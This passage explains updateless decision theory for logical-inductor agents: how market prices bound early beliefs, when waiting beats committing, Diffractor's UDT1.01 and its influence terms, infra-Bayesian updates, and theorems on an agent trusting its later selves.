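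Market prices don't enforce such a budget. Two traders who bet fractions of a cent against each other can set just as extreme a price as two who bet thousands of dollars. Prices could therefore imply a large influence in a great many situations, even though hardly anyone had bet money on it. Such estimates tend to lock the agent permanently into terrible decisions, while the traders responsible lose very little.

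Diffractor suggests using auctions in which a bidder must pay the amount it claims upfront and is refunded only the next day. Suppose a trader with 10 dollars wants to claim an influence of 90 cents in each of 1,000 situations. In an ordinary market, it may be able to do this for almost nothing if no one opposes it, but in an auction it can afford only 11 such claims a day. The auction that Oesterheld and colleagues use to choose actions has a similar effect, because a hypothesis can't promise more than it can pay. Nobody has worked out how to combine an auction with the floor-by-floor market, though Diffractor expects this to be tricky but not impossible.

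### How far up the good prices go

A trader that carries all its money up from floor to floor, finds every price reasonable and never stops will lose everything. The bank can check only finitely many floors, so it assumes the trader made bad bets higher up and lends it nothing.

To avoid this, the trader must leave some money behind as it climbs. If it starts with a dollar and leaves half of what it has on each floor, it will have less than a tenth of a cent after ten floors. A more patient trader could leave 1/2 of its money on floor 1, 1/3 of the remainder on floor 2, 1/4 of the remainder on floor 3, and so on. It would still have a tenth of a cent after floor 999. But if all of a trader's money is eventually left on one floor or another, the amount it still carries shrinks toward zero as it climbs. Another trader can save its money for the high floors, outbid everyone who spent money on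 the way, and set absurd prices there.

A program also cannot always tell which traders are safe. A trader that leaves 25 cents on floor 1, and half as much on each later floor as on the one below, will leave only 50 cents in total. The other 50 cents are never left on any floor. Its behaviour on any finite number of floors could match that of a trader that loses nothing.

Stopping at a finite sentence length leads to a different problem. Suppose that on day m a trader checks sentences up to length Ack(m,m), where Ack is the Ackermann function, and corrects any bad prices it finds. If it has money left, it buys an obviously true sentence of length Ack(m,m) and gets the money back on day Ack(m,m). A trader that starts on day 2 is next active on day 7, and then not until day Ack(7,7), a number far too long to write out. It can keep the prices of very long sentences sensible, but only on extremely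 rare days.

A trader in an ordinary market can watch prices and commit its money only when it sees a mistake. In the hotel, it has to carry its money up before it can see the prices there, so even an unsuccessful search ties up money.

A trader that climbs less far gets its money back sooner, so it can trade more often. If it goes only to floor 2m on day m and gets its money back on day 2m, it can trade on days 2, 4, 8 and so on, or 19 days in the first million. It could also trade on the days in between by dividing its money into portions. On day 1,000 it would need about 1,000 portions, each a thousandth of its money. With the Ackermann function in place of 2m, it would need far too many portions for this to be practical.

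How far good prices can extend on a typical day depends on whether such small portions are enough. Diffractor is nearly certain that for any constant c, sentences of length up to cn are well priced on day n in the limit. Diffractor also thinks, from memory, that this holds for lengths up to any polynomial in n. Beyond that, the longer the sentences, the rarer the days on which they are sensibly priced, but Diffractor doesn't remember the exact theorem. The post proves none of these claims, and even if they are true, they hold only in the limit.

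An agent should therefore expect its early beliefs about extremely distant questions to be garbage. Diffractor suspects that any method of giving an agent early opinions about everything it might later learn would meet the same obstacles in another form, but has not proved this either.

No proof or repair of the construction appears to have followed. The series was planned as ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but its page lists only the first five. Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) continues the work on updateless decision theory with a different approach, sketching results about *tiling*, which concerns the properties an agent would keep if it could modify itself.

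## When to act now, wait, or defer to an earlier self

On any given day, an agent that distrusts its early beliefs can act on the beliefs it has, think for longer to get better ones, or do what some earlier self would have wanted. There is a strong general argument for waiting, but where it fails, acting now or deferring to an earlier self can be better.

### What waiting is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent that follows the laws of probability and picks the option with the highest expected utility. If the information might lead the agent to a better choice, it raises the agent's expected utility.

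Suppose action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 0.5 on the agent's present beliefs. More thinking will show that B is really worth either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. An agent that must choose now takes A and gets 0.6. An agent that waits takes B if B turns out to be worth 0.9, and otherwise takes A, so it expects

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

In general, if x is what the agent will find out and U(a, x) is the value of action a when x is true,

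max_a E[U(a, x)] ≤ E[max_a U(a, x)].

On the left, the agent has to pick one action for every x. On the right, it can pick a different action for each.

In the example, waiting is worth it unless the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.15. If B would instead turn out to be worth either 0.55 or 0.45, the agent would take A either way and gain nothing by waiting. So the agent benefits from foreseeing how far its beliefs will move, even if it can't foresee the direction.

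Good's theorem is about a coherent reasoner who learns new facts. Diffractor sketches a version for logical inductors, whose beliefs also change through thinking alone. Let V_n(a) be the expected utility of action a on day n, and let f(n) be a later day when the agent could decide instead.

1. Whatever the later prices turn out to be, the best later estimate is at least as high as the later estimate of any particular action a: max_b V_f(n)(b) ≥ V_f(n)(a).
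2. The agent's expectations on day n should respect this: E_n("max_b V_f(n)(b)") ≳ E_n("V_f(n)(a)").
3. By iterated expectations, the agent's present estimate matches the later one it expects: E_n("V_f(n)(a)") ≈ V_n(a).
4. This is true of every action, including the one that looks best today, so E_n("max_b V_f(n)(b)") ≳ max_a V_n(a).

In the example, the best later estimate is either 0.9 or 0.6, which averages 0.75. The later estimates of A average 0.6 and those of B average 0.5, the same as today's estimates.

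The number of actions has to be small, and the conclusion holds only for large n, like everything else that follows from iterated expectations. Step 3 also hides a difficulty. V_n(a) is the value of choosing a *today*, whereas the later estimate is the value of choosing a on day f(n), after a delay. The argument therefore needs a further assumption:

value of choosing a now ≤ the later estimate of a that the agent expects if it waits.

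Diffractor calls this the most critical and dubious assumption in the argument, and gives two kinds of case in which it fails.

### When waiting loses

The assumption can fail if another agent responds only to commitments it can see now. Suppose an opponent can't work out what the agent would do after more thought. If the agent commits to A today, the opponent will give way, which adds 0.2 to the value of A. Acting now is then worth 0.8, and waiting is still worth 0.75.

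Waiting would again be better if the opponent could predict the agent's later choice and gave way whenever that choice was going to be A. The agent would then get 0.9 from B half the time and 0.8 from A the other half, for an average of 0.85, compared with 0.8 from committing today. So the agent has a reason to hurry only if it would lose the advantage by waiting.

The assumption can also fail if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong. Suppose a fault in the agent's program will make it value A at 0 on the later day but estimate B accurately. The later self will then always choose B, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take A today.

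A less obvious kind of error satisfies the assumption and still makes waiting a mistake. Suppose the agent expects its later estimate of B to be 0.9 or 0.1, as before, but thinks B will really be worth only 0.55 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The average is 0.5 either way, so iterated expectations hold exactly. The agent would choose B whenever the later estimate was 0.9, and waiting would be worth

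0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.575,

which is less than the 0.6 from acting now. The four steps show that the best later *estimate* will be high on average. To conclude that waiting is actually good, the agent must also trust the estimates it will act on, as the self-trust theorems say a logical inductor eventually does.

### Why an agent can't plan for everything it will think

Waiting lets an agent respond to things it didn't foresee, but the agent then gives up the benefits of a fixed plan. It could avoid this tradeoff if it could decide in advance how to respond to everything it might learn. Diffractor divides observations into two kinds to explain why this is impossible.

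An observation is *plannable* if the agent could write down a response to it beforehand, in a table that lists an action for each case, such as "If the light is red, stop." An *unplanned* observation is any other information that affects what the agent does, including the results of its own calculations. To fill in the table, the agent has to calculate numbers such as the expected utility of making a sandwich when it is in the kitchen but not hungry. Different numbers would have led to a different table, so the agent is responding to them even though they don't appear in the table.

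Suppose an agent will make 20 yes-or-no observations and choose between two actions before each one. It can be in about a million different situations, and a table listing an action for each is easy to store. But as Diffractor points out, the number of possible tables grows double-exponentially with the number of observations. In this example, that number has over 315,000 digits. If other agents can respond to the whole table, each table may have a different value, and finding the best one takes an enormous amount of computation.

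Adding the results of these calculations to the table only creates more results to plan for, and some of the new questions are very strange. For example, the agent would have to estimate an action's effect when it thinks that effect is slightly positive, compared with when it thinks the effect is negative.

Running a logical inductor for a while and then committing to a plan, as policy selection does, doesn't change this. The agent can plan for what it will see later, but the inductor's prices on the day it makes the plan are observations it had no plan for. Diffractor complains that in a textbook treatment of updateless agents, the same information is hidden in the prior, with no explanation of how the agent got it.

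Diffractor therefore settles for a weaker requirement. An agent doesn't have to make the best use of its unplanned observations, but it shouldn't do worse than it would by fixing an action in advance for each plannable observation and ignoring everything it thinks of later.

### UDT1.01

Diffractor's UDT1.01 is an attempt to meet this requirement. Its name places it between two versions of updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and 2010. UDT1.0 chooses one action at a time. In a situation o, it picks the action a with the highest value of

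E_p(u, given that I do a in situation o),

where u is utility and p is the agent's prior, which it doesn't update on having reached o. UDT1.1 uses the prior to choose the whole plan at once.

*Understanding Trust* shows the difference with a two-button game. An agent presses red or green, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. UDT1.1 chooses green both times. UDT1.0 considers each press separately, so if it thinks the other press is red with probability above 2/3, red has the higher expected payoff on this press too.

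An agent using UDT1.01 starts from an estimate of what it does in every situation and considers small changes to that estimate, instead of searching for the best overall plan. In its present situation, it takes the action that would raise expected utility most if it took that action slightly more often.

This sounds too crude to work, but it can do well when the agent's beliefs about itself are good. Suppose an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, where p is also the probability that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is

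0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Fighting slightly more often helps if p is below 1/4 and hurts if p is above it. UDT1.01 therefore fights when the agent's price for "I will fight" is below 25 cents, and plays safe when the price is above 25 cents. A good logical inductor keeps the price of such a self-referential sentence very close to 25 cents, so the agent ends up fighting about a quarter of the time.

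Small changes can also lead an agent to a plan that is better than similar plans but not necessarily the best overall. In the button example, an agent that expects itself to press red will keep pressing red for 5 dollars.

### Whose beliefs to use

UDT1.01 estimates the effect of an action by adding up four terms. Diffractor calls an effect *causal* if it reaches the future by ordinary means or because something later responds to what the agent did. An effect is *retrocausal* if the action changes the agent's own past because something predicted it. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him 10,000 dollars once she is in town. By then paying no longer helps her, but she would still be in the desert if she were someone who wouldn't pay. An effect is *acausal* if it occurs in situations that didn't come about, as when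 Omega would have rewarded the agent if a coin had landed the other way.

Diffractor didn't expect the fourth term, which came out of the mathematics. It corrects for errors that an earlier self expected a later one to make, in particular failing to account for the special power of early commitments.

| Term | What it covers | Whose beliefs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | what happens from now on | the present self's |
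| Retrocausal | the agent's past, through predictions of this action | those of the past self who thinks this action affects it |
| Acausal | situations that didn't come about | those of the latest self who didn't know which way things would go |
| Correction | a later self's predictable mistakes | those of the earlier self who expected them |

Except for the causal term, the rule is to use the most recent self who could still have made a binding promise and hadn't yet seen the result. If Omega tosses a coin at noon and asks the agent for 10 dollars at one o'clock, that self is the one at 11:59.

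The self at 12:30 knows more, but it would refuse to pay because it knows the coin has gone against the agent, and the self at 11:59 would want to rule out that reasoning. Last week's self could have promised to pay, but it would rather leave the decision to a later self that knows more and can promise just as effectively. The agent can't consult its self at two o'clock, because it hasn't had those thoughts yet. It also shouldn't use the beliefs it would have had if the coin had landed the other way, since a self with those beliefs never had the power to bind this one. If Omega had used a digit of π instead of a coin, there might be no fact about what the agent would have believed had the digit been different.

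Policy selection needs one function f to set how far back the agent goes for every question. In UDT1.01 this depends on the question, so a digit that the agent can compute early needn't force it to use a crude belief state for everything else. But an agent doesn't always learn a mathematical fact at a definite moment, as it does the result of a coin toss. If the price of a conjecture rises from 50 cents to 99 over a thousand days, no single day is obviously the last one on which the agent didn't know.

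The agent can override its earlier self when the immediate loss is large enough. With a fair coin, the causal term for paying Omega is −5 dollars and the acausal term is 50 dollars. Suppose the agent finds, when Omega asks, that it needs the 10 dollars for a purchase worth 1,000 dollars to it. The causal term for paying falls to −500 dollars, which outweighs the acausal 50, so the agent keeps the money. Diffractor compares this to a promise made when a life was at stake, which needn't be kept when the world is at stake.

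### Limiting the hold of early beliefs

An early self with bad beliefs could do lasting damage through the last three terms. Suppose it is convinced that the world rewards one particular plan and severely punishes any departure from it, however late. Even if the agent later sees overwhelming evidence that no one is enforcing the plan, it could treat that evidence as part of an unreal situation and keep following the plan for the sake of the real one.

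Diffractor uses influence measures to describe when this happens. In the simplest case, the agent always has two actions and two possible observations. If the influence of situation s on the start of time is 0.03, then switching the action in s changes the probability of the first observation by three percentage points. As a rough guide, ordinary considerations decide what the agent does in s if

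probability of reaching s > influence of s on the start.

After ten evenly balanced observations, the agent is in a situation that had a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the early self gives the agent's action there an influence of 0.0001, ordinary effects count about ten times as much as effects on the start. With an influence of 0.01, effects on the start count about ten times as much as ordinary effects.

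In some environments, the influences on any one observation can add up to at most 1. Suppose the probability of each observation is a constant plus a separate contribution from each situation, which depends only on what the agent does there. If 200 situations each had an influence of 0.03, the agent could switch its actions so that every contribution moved in the same direction, changing the probability by 6. This is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1.

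This also limits how often the agent defers to its early self. It does so in situations where the early self's influence is at least as large as the probability of reaching the situation. Since the influences add up to at most 1, the probabilities of reaching these situations do too. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of such situations the agent will go through, so on average it defers to its early self at most once.

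However, that average depends on the probabilities in the measure. If the early self gives the history the agent is living through a one-in-a-billion chance, an influence of one in a hundred million is enough to control the agent's action. Diffractor notes that the agent can keep deferring frequently forever in histories that seem very improbable. Bounded influence protects the agent from an early self that exaggerates its own importance, but an early self can also be badly wrong about what is likely to happen.

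An agent using UDT1.01 doesn't need to know how each action affects every other situation. For example, it may have found that refusing to reveal secrets generally helps, without working out which situations benefit. For 20 yes-or-no observations and two actions, recording every influence takes about 4 trillion numbers, even if all the effects add up. Recording only how each later action affects an earlier self's probabilities and expected utility takes about 2 million, leaving out constant factors. This smaller count still doubles with each further observation. Diffractor suggests grouping similar situations but doesn't know a principled way to do it.

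### What the optimality claim leaves open

Diffractor considers an agent that chooses which algorithm to run in each situation, and claims that shifting a little probability towards UDT1.01 in any one situation is at least as good as shifting it towards any other algorithm, whatever the agent currently does. If this is true everywhere, an agent that keeps making such shifts ends up running UDT1.01.

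The claim requires the agent to have good estimates of its own plan and of how its actions influence other situations. Its earlier and later estimates of these effects must also be consistent, because the formula for UDT1.01 comes from equating the gain an earlier self expects with an average over what later selves will believe. Diffractor calls the assumptions "concerningly strong" and leaves a full discussion for later.

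Diffractor couldn't put a logical inductor directly into UDT1.01. Even the market with infinitely many floors blocks the trade that would make earlier and later estimates agree, and it lets traders claim a large influence at almost no cost. Diffractor wants influence to fall off quickly enough that a self in the very distant future ignores the earliest selves. The earliest selves have worthless beliefs about the distant self's situation, but if they also believe that nothing it does affects them, it can safely consult a later one instead.

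### An update that keeps the original plan

UDT1.01 takes part of its structure from infra-Bayesianism, in which earlier and later selves agree by construction. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments and picks the plan with the best worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each possibility as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The pair gives a return g the value λ × E_μ[g] + b. After an observation, the pair becomes

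(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. An ordinary Bayesian discards the histories that the observation rules out. Here the agent moves their expected return into the offset and keeps counting it.

Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin, and the agent considers one environment where Omega expects it to pay and another where Omega expects it to refuse. The theory can exclude mistaken predictions by giving the agent an unlimited reward whenever Omega is wrong, so that such a case is never the worst one. Before the toss, paying is worth the usual 45 dollars and refusing is worth nothing.

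Now the coin lands so that Omega asks for money. In the environment where Omega expects payment, the scale becomes 0.5 and the offset becomes 0.5 × 100 = 50. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 50 = 45 dollars, exactly as before. Refusing is still worth nothing, so the agent keeps to its plan. (The full rule then rescales the values, which doesn't change their order.)

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves" Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar puzzles. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple repeated choices with finitely many outcomes. It took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in an environment where some of the uncertainty had no known probabilities.

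The update keeps the early judgement even if it was poor. If the agent began with a 5% chance that the coin would favour it, the offset is only 5, and paying is worth 0.95 × (−10) + 5 = −4.50 dollars. The later self refuses to pay, as the earlier self would have wanted, although the earlier self had no good reason for its 5%. To compute the offset, the agent also has to know what its plan does in the situations it is no longer in, which is difficult when there are millions of them. UDT1.01 borrows the idea of tracking the probability of getting into a situation and the expected utility of not getting into it, but lets the agent estimate both roughly.

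### Trusting a choice before knowing what it is

An earlier self has no reason to bind a later self that it trusts. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, looks for conditions under which an earlier self trusts a later one. One self trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. It follows almost immediately that UDT1.1 trusts its later selves, as long as an agent's rewards depend only on its behavior, because modifying itself achieves nothing that the agent couldn't achieve by planning to behave the same way. But UDT1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so no self really has to trust another.

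The main theorem is about UDT1.0, which chooses one action at a time without knowing in advance what it will do elsewhere. The theorem requires five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | forcing a later action is worth the same as only pretending to force it and then taking it anyway |
| Limited self-modification | each modification fixes one action in one other situation, and can't force further modifications |
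| Faith in joint argmax | "I will take whichever action belongs to the best pair" is worth at least as much as the best pair of actions |
| Action coordination | the agent is certain that the best action elsewhere, judged alone, also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | the agent is certain that it follows UDT1.0, but needn't know which actions result |

Under these assumptions, UDT1.0 never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. Suppose the agent could force itself to take action c in situation t. By fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to modify itself now and taking c in t anyway, which can't be worth more than the best pair of actions for the two situations. By the third assumption, the best pair is worth no more than the best action now, given that the agent will take the pair's other action in t. By the last two assumptions, the agent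 already expects to take that action in t, so modifying itself is worth no more than taking the best action now.

Most of the difficulty is in the third assumption, which has much the same role as the critical assumption in the argument for waiting. The agent must rate its future choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice would be, but it doesn't have to know. *Understanding Trust* compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that thought it might overlook the best move would have a reason to commit to a move today.

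The theorem also takes the prior as given. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport don't want a logical inductor to always defer to its poor early beliefs, and they use a variant of Omega's game to illustrate the behavior they want. Omega has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. Omega will ask for 10 dollars if the real toss lands heads and may pay 100 dollars if it lands tails.

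Suppose Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after seeing the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then pay only if the probability of heads given those tosses is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, that probability is 9/10 and the agent pays. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12 and the agent refuses. Suppose instead that Omega bases its payment on how likely the agent was to pay overall, averaged over everything it might have seen. Paying after any particular series of tosses then adds 50 dollars times the probability of that series and costs at most 10 dollars times the same probability, so the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it has seen.

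An updateless agent can use new information freely when its response doesn't affect what happens in other cases. *Understanding Trust* has no proof that an agent would do this with the results of calculation. It is unclear even what would count as an observation during calculation, since thinking changes many beliefs at once. One could treat the whole list of prices as the observation, but a sentence stating all of a day's prices is too long to have a price that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such sentences, under which a logical inductor's later changes in belief would count as Bayesian updates on what it has observed about itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture that these rules, along with further conditions that carry beliefs from short sentences to long ones, would make a version of UDT1.0 possible. An earlier attempt by Demski and Soto produced a version that *Understanding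 Trust* describes as not very good.

### Possibilities the early self never considered

An early self may also be unaware of some possibilities. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin propose *open-minded updatelessness* for this case. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include it and then follows the plan that is best under the revised prior. It still doesn't update on ordinary evidence about which possibility is true.

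For example, an agent might plan to pay Omega because the plan is worth $45 on average. It then learns that it might instead have met a rival predictor, who gives $1,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If the agent's revised prior assigns a 10% chance to meeting the rival, paying is worth 0.9 × $45 = $40.50 and refusing is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100. The open-minded agent switches to refusing, even if Omega is standing in front of it, while an agent that kept its original prior would go on paying.

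The answer depends on the 10%, which is supposed to be what the early self would have believed if it had thought of the rival. A logical inductor's early prices don't show this, because every unlisted sentence has a price of 0. Beliefs on demand would give a number, but it might be useless if the question is far enough from anything the early self had thought about.
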